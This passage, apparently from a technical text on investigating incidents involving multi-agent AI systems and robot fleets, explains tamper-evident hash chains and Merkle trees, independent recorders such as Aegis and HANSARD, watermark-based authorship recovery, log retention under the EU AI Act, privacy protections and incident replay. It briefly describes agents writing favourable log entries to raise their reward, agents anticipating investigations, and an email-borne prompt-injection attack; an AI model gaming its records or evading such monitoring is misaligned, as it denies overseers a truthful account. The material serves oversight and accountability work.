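A hash, the short code computed from a piece of data, has a fixed length, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data that share one. A hash chain uses this to link each entry to all the earlier ones:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ rₜ)

Here rₜ is entry number t, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Each hash hₜ therefore depends on the new entry and, through the previous hash, on every earlier entry.

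Readers can check this by hand with a toy hash function that joins the digits, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. In this example, robot 12's policy chose "wait" three times while a worn brake let the robot roll. The robot's log contains its movement in millimetres at each step, and the chain starts from h₀ = 11. The right-hand columns show what happens if someone later changes the second entry from 030 to 000.

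| Entry | Original movement | Original calculation | Original hash | Changed movement | Changed calculation | Changed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | 11000 mod 97 | 39 | 000 | 11000 mod 97 | 39 |
| 2 | 030 | 39030 mod 97 | 36 | 000 | 39000 mod 97 | 06 |
| 3 | 012 | 36012 mod 97 | 25 | 012 | 06012 mod 97 | 95 |

The third entry's hash has changed even though the entry itself has not, so an investigator who knows that the last hash should be 25 can tell that something earlier is different. The toy function has only 97 possible results, so two different logs would often share a hash by chance. SHA-256, a common real hash function, produces 32 bytes, which makes a chance match practically impossible.

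An investigator has to compare the log's final hash with a copy kept somewhere else. Anyone who can rewrite the entries can usually rewrite the hashes beside them too, which leaves the altered log consistent. A log that is missing its last hour also looks sound, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The logging system must therefore regularly send the latest hash to a machine that the people and programs with access to the log can't change.

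That machine could belong to the robots' manufacturer or an insurer. Organisations that don't trust one another can also hold each other's hashes. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) proposes a similar way to link the tamper-evident histories of mutually distrustful services.

An entry is not protected until a hash that covers it has left the machine. If robot 7 sent its latest hash at the start of each second, the hash sent at 14:27:11.0 would cover its choice to drive forward at 14:27:10.8. It would not cover the eight steps from 14:27:11.1 to the impact at 14:27:11.8, which are the steps an investigator would most want to trust. There is little reason to send hashes less often than every step, because a 32-byte hash per step would add only 12.8 kB a second for all 40 robots.

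Nian, Yuan and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels: none, append-only (entries can't be deleted or reordered), hash-chained, and signed. A digital signature lets an outsider check who vouched for the entries without relying on the original system. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. They point out that a signature added after an incident covers only the time since the signing. An operator who signs robot 7's log two days after the collision can prove that nobody has changed it since, but can't rule out changes made during those two days.

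### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is awkward because the checker needs every later entry to get from that one to the latest hash. If the whole fleet shares one day-long chain, checking a randomly chosen record takes 17.28 million other records on average, or about 20 GB. If the chain linked hashes of the records instead of the records themselves, the checker would still need about 550 MB.

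A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs. With four records A, B, C and D, the software hashes each record, then hashes A's and B's hashes together, and does the same for C and D. It then hashes the two results to get a single value called the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The checker recalculates the root from these and compares it with the root held elsewhere.

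A proof for one record in a log of four needs two supporting hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. The fleet's 34.56 million daily records slightly exceed 2²⁵ (about 33.55 million), so a proof needs about 26 hashes, which take up 832 bytes. The robots' manufacturer could check one disputed record from robot 7 without seeing any other record from the warehouse.

Crosby and Wallach built a version of this for logs that keep growing in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). In their comparison for a log of 80 million events, a proof takes 800 MB with a hash chain and 3 KB with their tree. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, including the signatures, so hardware of that period could have kept up with the fleet's 400 events a second.

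Their tree also lets the operator prove that new records were added without changing the old ones. Suppose the operator published one root when the log had three records and another when it had seven. To show an auditor that the longer log still begins with the same three records, the operator sends five hashes: one for records 1 and 2 together, one each for records 3 and 4, one for records 5 and 6 together, and one for record 7. The auditor recalculates the old root from the hashes that cover records 1 to 3, and the new root from all five. If both match the published roots, the first three records have not changed.

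The fleet's storage scheme deletes most recurrent states after seven days and most images after 14 days. If the recorder hashed each record as a single block, these deletions would look like tampering. The recorder should instead hash the states and images separately and include their hashes in the record. After an image is deleted, its 32-byte hash remains, and the rest of the record can still be checked. Crosby and Wallach describe a tree that also lets an operator delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that no others were deleted.

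These methods expose changes but can't stop anyone from wiping a disk. They also work only if somebody runs the checks. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one honest auditor, and note that tampering with an event will go unnoticed if nobody audits it. Auditors also have to compare the roots they receive, in case the operator shows different versions of the log to different people.

The best-known system of this kind covers the certificates that identify websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs in which anyone can look for certificates that an authority should not have issued. Comparing the logs that different users see has been harder in practice. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues wrote in *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) that the few existing protocols for this were unsuited to near-term deployment and required blind trust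 in a global set of auditors. A warehouse has far fewer parties, so its operator could simply publish each root where all of them can read it.

Neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree detects an entry that was false when the recorder wrote it. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious program could submit garbage to the log, and their system guarantees only that it stays unchanged. The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that falsified entries are a practical concern.

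### Recorders outside the agents

If robot 7's control software writes its own log, the log ends when the software crashes, which is when investigators most need it. A bug that corrupts an observation may also corrupt the logged copy. A separate recorder with its own power supply avoids both problems by reading sensor data and motor commands directly from the robot's internal network.

Reinforcement learning adds another reason to use a recorder that the agent's actions can't affect. If the training code calculates the reward from entries that the agent writes, favourable entries raise the reward just as good work does, and the policy may learn to produce them even if no one intended it to.

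For agents that act through software tools, the natural place for a recorder is between the model and the tools it calls. Nian, Yuan and colleagues report results for Aegis, one such recorder that some of them developed. Before a tool runs, Aegis checks the call against a set of rules and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It writes a signed, hash-chained entry with the tool's name, arguments and output, the time and its own decision.

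In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. These delays are small compared with the one to 30 seconds a language model takes to respond. The log entries usually identified the agent that made a call but not the whole chain of agents that had passed the task along, so they would need the message links discussed earlier.

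An agent can't use a tool through Aegis without leaving a log entry, which is the strongest protection against missing entries. Laurie and colleagues have a similar aim for websites, where browsers would eventually refuse any certificate that does not appear in a log. Requiring an entry before every action is risky for a moving robot, because at 1.5 metres a second it travels 3.5 centimetres during a 23-millisecond delay. A command to stop should never wait for a log entry. An operator could still require an entry before less urgent actions, such as accepting a new order.

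### Comparing independent records

Most events leave traces in more than one place. Suppose a language-model agent sends requests to a file server. The agent's transcript lists them, a recorder at the edge of its environment counts them on the way out, and the server logs those it receives. The table shows invented totals.

| Agent's transcript | Environment's recorder | File server's log | Likely explanation |
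|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 215 | 215 | The transcript lacks three requests |
| 215 | 212 | 212 | The transcript lists three requests that never left the environment |
| 215 | 215 | 212 | Three requests failed on the way, or the server did not log them |
| 212 | 212 | 215 | Three requests took a route without a recorder, or came from another program using the same account |

An investigator with only the transcript would not have noticed any of these differences. The comparison should use the identifier of each request, because the totals still match when one request is missing and another is invented.

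A second record is more useful the less it depends on the first. If two recorders each miss 1% of events for unrelated reasons, both will miss about one event in 10,000. If they run the same faulty code, they may miss the same 1%, and their agreement is then weak evidence that the record is complete. In the warehouse, robot 12's wheel sensor and its position report may agree because the software calculates the position from the wheel's rotation. A slipping wheel would make both wrong. The ceiling cameras don't depend on the wheel, so they can reveal the error.

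### HANSARD: a design for untrusted recorders

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) presents a design that assumes the agents under investigation produce the record. It considers groups of agents from different companies that exchange messages, share memory and act for a person who gave them only a general goal. The agents may anticipate an investigation, and someone may control part of the logging system. The design therefore records an agent's explanation of its own reasoning as something to be explained, not as evidence of what caused its actions.

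Before the agents run, the operator publishes a sealed "readiness profile" that lists the channels the system will record, the known channels it won't, and how long the operator will keep the data. With it, investigators can later tell evidence that the operator never promised from evidence that has gone missing.

Recorders sit at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes, and task delegation. They are not agents and do not follow instructions in the content they record. Each recorder numbers and hash-chains its entries and continuously publishes a root hash. A missing number triggers an alarm when the next entry arrives.

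The guarantee of completeness covers only the channels with a recorder. In the invented collision, robot 12's corner affected robot 7's scan through a channel that bypassed all five recording points, so a fleet would need the ceiling cameras as a sixth recording point. Sardianos and colleagues accept that an organisation's records can't expose a recorder it controls. Those records can only make it likely that the recorder's log will disagree with someone else's.

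This leads them to limit what an investigator may claim. Each level in the table requires the evidence of the one before it.

| Level | Evidence | What an investigator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible account based on the log | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed log with proofs of integrity and completeness | What the log recorded |
| E2 | Replays that show the effect of removing an event, with a stated uncertainty | What caused the harm |
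| E3 | Agreement between independent recorders in different organisations | Which person or organisation was responsible |

The operator's preparations determine the highest level an investigation can reach. Without sealed recording, every finding stays at E0. In the warehouse, where one company owns the robots, cameras and servers, an investigation could reach E3 only if an outside party also kept records. The rule sensibly guards against overconfident conclusions from a log, but it is too strict for physical evidence. A worn brake on robot 12 would support a finding about the cause even if nobody had sealed the log.

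HANSARD also has a measure for harm that no single agent was necessary for. Let v(S) be the probability that removing a set of agents S would have prevented the harm, and let A be the set of all the agents. The measure is:

ρ = (v(A) − Σ v({a})) / v(A)

The sum runs over the agents one at a time. Suppose two traffic coordinators both sent robot 12 the same bad route. Removing only one would not have prevented the crash, so both individual values are 0. Removing both would have prevented it, so v(A) = 1 and ρ = 1, which means the harm came from the combination. An investigator who tested the agents only one by one would clear both coordinators. If each coordinator had instead supplied an essential half of the route, removing either would have prevented the crash, and ρ would be (1 − 2) / 1 = −1.

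Sardianos and colleagues report no experiments and describe their proposal as "an architecture, not a system". Other work supports some of its parts. Crosby and Wallach's prototype shows that sealing a log at this rate is feasible, and Aegis shows that recording tool calls can be quick. Nobody has measured the overhead of running all five recorders together. The measure ρ is uncalibrated, and a related live alarm may go off constantly in systems that keep spare agents as backups. Replays may also be invalid if the provider of a commercial model changes it without notice, and the investigator would then have to give up any claim at E2.

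### Recovering authorship when the log is missing

Text often leaves the system that produced it. For example, someone may copy a report by five agents into an email without its log. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor could determine which agent wrote which part without the log.

The method has to be in place when the agents write. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) according to probabilities. Each agent has a secret key that slightly raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others. Readers don't notice the difference, but an auditor with the keys can score every token against each key. Scores for the right key average above zero, while scores for the wrong keys average about zero. The auditor averages the scores over 64 tokens at a time and looks for places where the key with the highest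 average changes.

The tests ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, in groups of four, five or six agents arranged as a star, a chain or a tree. Across the nine combinations of size and arrangement, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. Two language models that saw the text but had no keys assigned only 19% to 32% correctly. Most of the benefit comes from having any hidden signal, since the better of two older marking schemes scored only 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points lower than the new one.

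All the agents in these tests were honest and embedded the signal as instructed. Replacing a tenth of the text segments with unmarked text lowered the accuracy by 5.6 points. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the signal. They found no significant loss in the agents' performance on arithmetic and school mathematics, though with 100 problems of each kind they could have missed a small one.

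Identifying which agent wrote a passage is also much easier than identifying which agent caused a failure. In a second experiment, the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs and had a language model name the agent at fault. The model was right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases with the recovered names, depending on the procedure, and in 0% to 4.2% without them. Even with the original names, it was right in only about a third to just over half of cases. A stronger model might do better, but an investigator could not rely on results like these to assign blame.

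*Auditable Agents* presents the same results as evidence that some information about responsibility can survive without a log. But Nian, Yuan and colleagues conclude that recovery cannot replace logging. It can't show whether an action broke a rule, repair an altered record or restore a field that nobody stored. It gives the order of passages in the final text, which may differ from the order in which the agents communicated. They also acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and they have not fully audited a deployed system.

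An operator who can get every agent to embed a keyed signal in its text can usually get them to keep a log too, so the method is most useful for text that has ended up where the log doesn't cover it. Robots leave no text, so there is no equivalent method for them. If robot 7's records disappeared, the ceiling cameras would still show its path into the junction, but not the distance its policy received or how close the policy came to choosing to wait.

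## How long to keep the record and who may read it

The operator of the invented fleet keeps step records for 183 days but most images for only 14, largely because of the price of storage. It also has to keep data long enough to investigate incidents that people discover late. But if it keeps everything for years, anyone who breaks in could read a detailed archive of where its staff were and what its customers ordered.

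### Choosing a period

The retention period must cover both the events that led to an incident and the time until someone discovers it. Suppose robot 12's brake wears down for 42 days, then fails to stop the robot from rolling into a shelf and cracking a customer's goods. The customer complains 60 days later. The first relevant record is then 102 days old, so a 90-day retention period would preserve the records of the collision but not those of the first signs of wear.

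An operator can estimate how often this will happen. The table uses an assumed exponential distribution for the time to discovery, with a mean of 60 days and progressively fewer long delays. The share of incidents discovered after more than t days is then e^(−t/60).

| Retention period | Incidents whose own records are gone at discovery | Incidents with part of the 42-day history gone |
|---|---|---|
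| 30 days | 61% | 100% |
| 90 days | 22% | 45% |
| 183 days | 5% | 10% |
| 365 days | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Under these assumptions, extending the retention period from 183 days to a year would save the full history of about one incident in eleven. The result depends heavily on the assumed delays. An operator's own figures for these delays may be too low, because incidents may go unrecognised once their records are gone.

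Some harms take much longer to appear. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that screens and interviews job applicants, decides whom to hire and then analyses how the recruits perform. A bias in its decisions might become apparent only when someone compares many companies that use such agents. Chan and colleagues therefore expect that some logs will have to be kept for a significant time after the agent is gone. If a new agent takes over the old one's inputs and memory, investigators may also need to join the two agents' logs.

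Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete activity logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation becomes necessary. They would set a longer period from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account. In the warehouse, this would mean keeping images longer for aisles that robots share with people, although those images also reveal the most about the staff.

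The operator of language-model agents has to check how long the model's provider keeps data. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. A year earlier, Chan and colleagues noted that Google's no-logging option still kept logs for 72 hours. Providers can change these terms, so the operator should rely on its current contract.

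The two-year period would help little if a group of agents caused harm together while each agent stayed within the usage policies and the provider detected no violation. With zero retention, the provider may have nothing to give an investigator. Ezell and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that strict eligibility rules for zero retention could at least reduce misuse. In either case, an operator that wants to be able to investigate should keep its own transcripts.

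### Stopping deletion after an incident

A hold is an instruction that stops the deletion of specified data. The operator should issue one as soon as somebody suspects an incident, because confirming it may take longer than the shortest retention period. The fleet's recurrent states, for instance, are kept for only seven days.

The hold should cover all 40 robots, because on the afternoon of the collision nobody would know that robot 31's stall mattered, and a hold on only robots 7 and 12 would let robot 31's records expire. It should also cover the run manifest, the policy weights, the reward code and any second copies of the log. Freezing a complete set of the fleet's stored data would cost about $130 a month, so the operator has no good reason to be selective in the first few days. The operator can narrow the hold later, and should set a review date so that a temporary archive of staff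 movements doesn't become permanent.

A hold works only if every deletion program checks for it. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system or that someone knows how to retrieve its logs (*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*). An operator can test both by placing a practice hold and asking an engineer to retrieve one robot's records from five months ago.

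### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) monitor its operation.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. These fields include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result, but not states, actions or rewards. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains that for other systems, the data to record depend on the risk assessment and the intended purpose. A provider could argue that a log of collisions and emergency stops is enough, and an authority could reply that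 nobody can identify a risk arising between two robots without a record of what each one observed.

The six-month minimum is in two other articles. *Article 19*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least that long, and *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets the same rule for deployers. Both require a longer period if the system's purpose calls for one, but other laws, especially on data protection, take precedence. If the robots sent their logs only to the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer would have to keep them. Neither article specifies whether raw camera images count as logs, so it is unclear whether the fleet's 14-day limit for images would comply.

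After a serious incident, a deployer must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report to the authorities as soon as it has established a causal link to the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. If the Act applied to the warehouse and its operator placed a hold only on the fifteenth day, most images of the collision would have been deleted the day before.

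The provider must then investigate. It has to tell the authorities before it alters the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who retrained robot 7 to see whether the fault disappeared, without first telling them, could break this rule. If the fleet kept learning in deployment, its policies would change without anyone deciding to change them, so the operator should pause training and preserve policy version 31.

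The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 repeats the definition of a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms. A stall in one aisle that causes an injury in another could therefore count. The draft also mentions a separate duty for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

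### Dates and coverage after the 2026 Omnibus

The high-risk rules do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponing them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logging requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

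Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act and does not state when the reporting duty starts to apply. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the final guidance was expected to apply, but it predates the Omnibus. A provider should get legal advice before assuming that the reporting duty has also moved to 2027.

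The Omnibus also changed which systems are covered. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the amendment, narrow the term "safety component" to systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only automation, convenience or better performance are excluded. Under this definition, a learned safety filter on robot 7 might count as a safety component while the robot's driving policy did not.

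For warehouse robots, the more important change is probably that the Omnibus moved the EU's Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. For most purposes, the Act does not apply directly to Section B products. Instead, the Commission can add AI requirements through secondary legislation under the Machinery Regulation, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* notes.

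| Multi-agent system | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Driving policies of the warehouse robots | Mostly outside; the Machinery Regulation applies |
| Language-model agents that together screen job applicants | Covered from December 2027 |
| Learned policies that keep an electricity grid within safe limits | Covered from December 2027 if they are safety components |
| Learned safety controls shared by several medical devices | Covered from August 2028 if the devices need third-party assessment |
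| Simulated football team used for research | Not high-risk |

According to the Omnibus recitals, the laws for Section B products will eventually include requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. These cover the logging capability in Article 12 but not the six-month retention rules in Articles 19 and 26. The fleet's operator would need to check whether any new machinery rules set their own retention period. Until those rules exist, the Machinery Regulation's essential safety requirements still apply in full, as the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

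The Act is also a poor fit for agents that belong to different companies. Articles 12, 19 and 26 cover each AI system's own logs, and do not require two companies whose agents share a server to use common message identifiers. Both companies could comply fully and still leave an investigator unable to match their logs.

A technical standard could close some of these gaps, but ISO/IEC 24970 was still awaiting publication in mid-2026. Publication alone would not give a company the legal presumption that it complies with the Act. In the EU, that presumption comes from harmonised standards that appear in the Official Journal, and the related European draft was also unfinished. The European Union gave delays in preparing standards as one reason for the Omnibus.

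### Protecting the people in the data

A fleet's images show staff at work, and its position data can show when somebody took a break. The inputs of language-model agents may include private emails or medical questions. Chan and colleagues warn that logs may count as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They also argue that if agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agents might be information about that person. Before employers use a high-risk system at work, they will have to inform the affected workers and their representatives.

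The operator can protect people without deleting the whole record, but each method makes an investigation harder.

| Method | Example in the warehouse | Cost to an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Software blurs people in the images | Nobody can see whether a worker's arm hid robot 12 |
| Pseudonyms | Badge 4471 becomes "P-83" in every log | The investigator can't find the worker for an interview |
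| Separate keys | Opening an image takes one key from the safety manager and one from a staff representative | Delay, or loss of the images if somebody loses a key |

Redaction does the most damage to an investigation because it can remove the record of what caused the incident. For example, software that strips emails from transcripts for privacy would also remove the instructions that an attack like EchoLeak hides in an email. If a policy uses camera images, blurring them prevents investigators from recomputing its decision exactly. Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators more complete logs if the case merits it. This works only if the operator redacts a copy and keeps the original.

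Replacing names with pseudonyms keeps the order of events and still shows which ones involved the same person. If "P-83" pushed robot 12 by hand on five days before the collision, the investigator can see the pattern without knowing the name. Changing the pseudonyms every day would protect staff better but hide that pattern. Pseudonyms give weak protection in a small workforce, because anyone with the rota can identify someone who works the night shift alone.

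The software should not create a pseudonym by hashing a badge number alone. Four-digit badges have only 10,000 possible numbers, so an ordinary computer can hash them all in well under a second and look for a match. Adding a long secret value before hashing prevents this, as long as the secret is stored elsewhere.

Encryption with separate keys loses the least evidence. The operator can encrypt images, positions and user text with different keys, so an engineer checking the brakes never has to open an image. When the retention period ends, the operator can destroy a key to make every copy of the data encrypted with it unreadable, including forgotten backups. A hold on deletion must therefore protect the keys as well as the files.

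### Levels of detail and access

In 2024, Chan and colleagues described a trade-off in how much detail to log. The options range from storing only summaries or samples of an agent's behaviour to recording everything it does, which a regulator might require in a high-risk setting. More detailed logs are more useful, but they cost more, take more expertise to analyse and raise greater privacy concerns. Chan and colleagues argue for limiting collection according to the risk of the activity.

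Chan and colleagues also separate what a deployer collects from what each reader can see. They would give each reader the minimum necessary for a legitimate purpose. A reader might receive totals, records without identities, or identifiable records, and a third party might decide on requests for identifiable data. Access might extend to the whole collection, to the results of approved searches, or only to particular records for which the reader has given a compelling reason.

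This separation is useful because the operator has to choose the level of detail before an incident, when nobody knows which fields will matter, but can decide on access afterwards. That favours collecting detailed logs and restricting access to them. The argument is weaker when people have reason to distrust whoever controls access. Chan and colleagues worry that governments or deployers could use such logs for excessive surveillance. Access rules don't protect data from an organisation that can change them, so preventing misuse by that organisation means not collecting the data.

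The main argument for letting outsiders investigate, made by Ezell and colleagues, is that developers have little reason to share some of their findings and may not use the best methods of causal analysis. Public incident databases can't make up for this because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which rarely include logs. A regulator or independent body could also compare incidents across companies and notice the same fault in several products.

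Developers have good reason to be cautious about sharing a complete record, because it can reveal proprietary code, customers' data and the weaknesses of a safety filter. Contracts or privacy laws may also forbid sharing parts of it. Ezell and colleagues add that companies are uncertain about their liability when they document incidents, that no dedicated secure system exists for sharing such data, and that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse it. These objections are mostly about the conditions of access. An investigator could work on the developer's premises or query the model through a restricted interface. OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to records after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

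Limiting outside investigators to records they request by name seriously handicaps a multi-agent investigation. An investigator who asked for the logs of robots 7 and 12 would have no reason to ask for robot 31's. It would be better to give the investigator pseudonymous step records from the whole fleet first, without images or customer names. Once these led to robot 31's stall, the investigator could ask for the images from that aisle and, if they showed a worker beside the robot, for the worker's name.

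## Replaying an incident from the record

Investigators can use the fleet's step records to re-create the collision between robots 7 and 12. Playback, the least demanding method, displays the logged states. Recomputation also needs the archived policy. Investigators feed it the logged observations and compare its action probabilities with the logged ones. Re-simulation restarts the environment from a saved state and simulates the events again, so it needs that state as well as the records and the policy.

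Simulators often store the data for playback and re-simulation separately. Genesis World's documentation page *Checkpoints and simulation state* describes a trajectory file with one frame per step and a checkpoint with every array of the simulation. The trajectory file is enough for playback, but re-simulation requires the checkpoint.

### Playback

Playback shows what happened and where each robot was. It does not run the policies or a simulator, so it still works when nobody has the original software. An investigator can draw all 40 robots on a floor plan, show robot 7's observation beside the estimated state, and easily see that the observation missed robot 12 at step 52,308.

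Replay often reveals faults in the record. If a robot jumps a metre between two steps, entries may be missing or its clock may have changed. If it drives through a shelf, its estimated position is wrong or the map is out of date. The display can also mislead if the software draws smooth motion between steps, because it fills in positions that nobody measured.

### Recomputing the decisions

Recomputation tests whether a particular policy, given the logged observation and memory, produces the logged probabilities. For step 52,308, the investigator loads policy version 31, the stored recurrent state and the observation, and checks whether the policy assigns a probability of 0.62 to "forward" and 0.32 to "wait".

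A match shows only that the record is consistent with the policy. The observation could still be inaccurate. Robot 7's probabilities, for example, would match perfectly even though the averaged distance hid robot 12. The record could also be forged, since anyone with the weights could invent an observation and compute the matching probabilities.

A single mismatch has many possible causes, but the pattern over thousands of steps usually narrows them down.

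| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Clear differences at almost every step | Wrong model version, preprocessing or normalisation values | Try the neighbouring versions |
| Matches just after a reset, differences later | Missing or wrong recurrent state | Recompute the memory from the last reset |
| One clear difference among thousands of matches | Altered or damaged entry | Check the entry's hash |
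| Tiny differences at almost every step | Numerical noise | Repeat on the original type of hardware |
| Matching probabilities, but actions that don't follow them | Fault in the code that draws actions | Compare the logged draws with the chosen actions |

If software recomputes the recurrent state instead of reading it from the log, one altered observation can also cause differences at later steps, until the next stored state.

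To tell noise from a real fault, the investigator needs to know how large the noise normally is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) measured this for language models. Its method is meant to help customers check that a provider is running the model it advertises, but an investigator could use it on a transcript.

The method relies on a common way of drawing tokens, in which the software gives each possible token a score, adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The same seed produces the same random numbers, so a trusted copy of the model should pick the same token unless its scores differ. The checker gives the trusted copy the logged text up to each point and compares its choice with the logged token. If they differ, the checker measures how far the logged token's total fell below the highest total. Averages from several acceptable setups show how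 much disagreement is harmless.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When a provider had secretly compressed the model's weights to four bits each, 300 tokens were enough to detect it almost perfectly. Smaller changes were much harder to detect, because even a slightly misconfigured model often picked the correct token more than 95% of the time. For one of the three models, the basic test couldn't reliably distinguish a small change in temperature (which sets how random the choices are) from the noise between two types of graphics processor. The test could tell them apart when the checker used the same type of processor as the provider, which is a good reason to log the hardware.

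Karvonen and colleagues also cite a bug at Anthropic that prevented the most likely tokens from being sampled and went unnoticed for weeks. With such a bug, the model's probabilities would be correct, but the sampled tokens would not follow them.

### Re-simulation

Re-simulation tests whether the same starting situation leads to the collision again. It is also the only kind of replay that lets an investigator change something and see what happens. It requires a more complete state than the positions shown in playback.

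*Simulation*, from the documentation for the physics simulator MuJoCo, lists what a saved state must contain for two copies of a simulation to continue identically. Besides positions and velocities, the list includes the internal state of motors, past control values that have yet to take effect, the time, and any forces applied from outside. It also includes the accelerations from the previous step, which the simulator uses as a first guess in its next calculation. Leaving out these accelerations has a negligible effect on the physics of one step, but in many systems such small differences grow exponentially. If a difference of a billionth of a metre doubled every second, it would reach 1.7 centimetres after 24 seconds.

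A replay also needs the same version of the simulator. According to the documentation of Gymnasium, a library of reinforcement-learning environments, the physics simulator MuJoCo behaves slightly differently from one version to the next. *Reproducibility and Determinism*, part of the documentation for the robot-training simulator Isaac Lab, guarantees identical results for rigid bodies on the same hardware and version, but not for cloth or soft bodies. Results can vary on other hardware. A simulated robot might therefore repeat its path exactly when carrying a cardboard box but not when carrying a sack.

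For a physical fleet, a mismatch can also mean that the simulator models the warehouse incorrectly. This can be a useful finding, for example if robot 12's brake was worn but the simulator models it as working.

An investigator replaying an incident among language-model agents has to decide what counts as a match. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines replays of failed runs in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps, and separates four requirements: the same printed output, the same changes to the database, the same result from the task checker, and the same hidden state for later programs to use. Two ways of reconstructing the runs differed greatly in how many replays passed a strict text comparison, but the difference mostly disappeared when only the final database and the task checker's result were compared. A replay may therefore print something different and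 still reach the same end state. It may also pass the task check but lack hidden state that matters later, such as a login that is about to expire.

### The run manifest

Recomputation and re-simulation both depend on the run manifest, which the operator writes once per run.

| Item | Example in the invented fleet | Consequence if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Policy version 31 and the file's hash | The investigator may recompute with the wrong policy |
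| Code and library versions | Preprocessing version 4, neural-network library | The same scan may produce a different observation |
| Environment version | Simulator and warehouse map | A simulated robot may drive through a shelf that staff have moved |
| Observation-normalisation values | Mean 4.0 m and standard deviation 1.0 m for the distance ahead | The policy receives wrongly scaled numbers |
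| Configuration | Numerical precision, rule for drawing actions, safety filter's threshold | The same probabilities may lead to another action |
| Hardware and batch size | Processor type; one decision at a time | Numerical noise is hard to separate from faults |
| Random-generator states | One for each robot, with every saved environment state | The investigator can't repeat the random draws |
| Saved environment states | One every ten seconds | Re-simulation has to start at the beginning of the shift |

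The last two items change during the run, so the manifest can contain only their starting values and the location of the later ones. With only a seed, the investigator would have to repeat every draw since 13:00 to reach the right one for step 52,308.

The normalisation values are easy to overlook because they are often stored outside the weights. For many policies, the software subtracts a mean from each observation and divides by a standard deviation before the policy receives it. With the values in the table, robot 7's distance of 5.55 metres becomes (5.55 − 4.0) / 1.0 = 1.55. Some training code keeps updating these values as new data arrives. If the investigator used a later mean of 4.5 and standard deviation of 1.5, the same distance would become 0.70, and the policy would give the wrong probabilities even with the weights it had during the incident.

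A language model's name is not enough to identify the system. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of companies offering the same model, Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they used tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports give the exact model and system version, and non-sensitive settings such as the temperature and random seeds. For severe incidents, they suggest giving investigators secure access to the same model version in the same software environment. They also want developers to log what changed in each version, which would help investigators find when a fault first appeared.

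### Policies that keep learning

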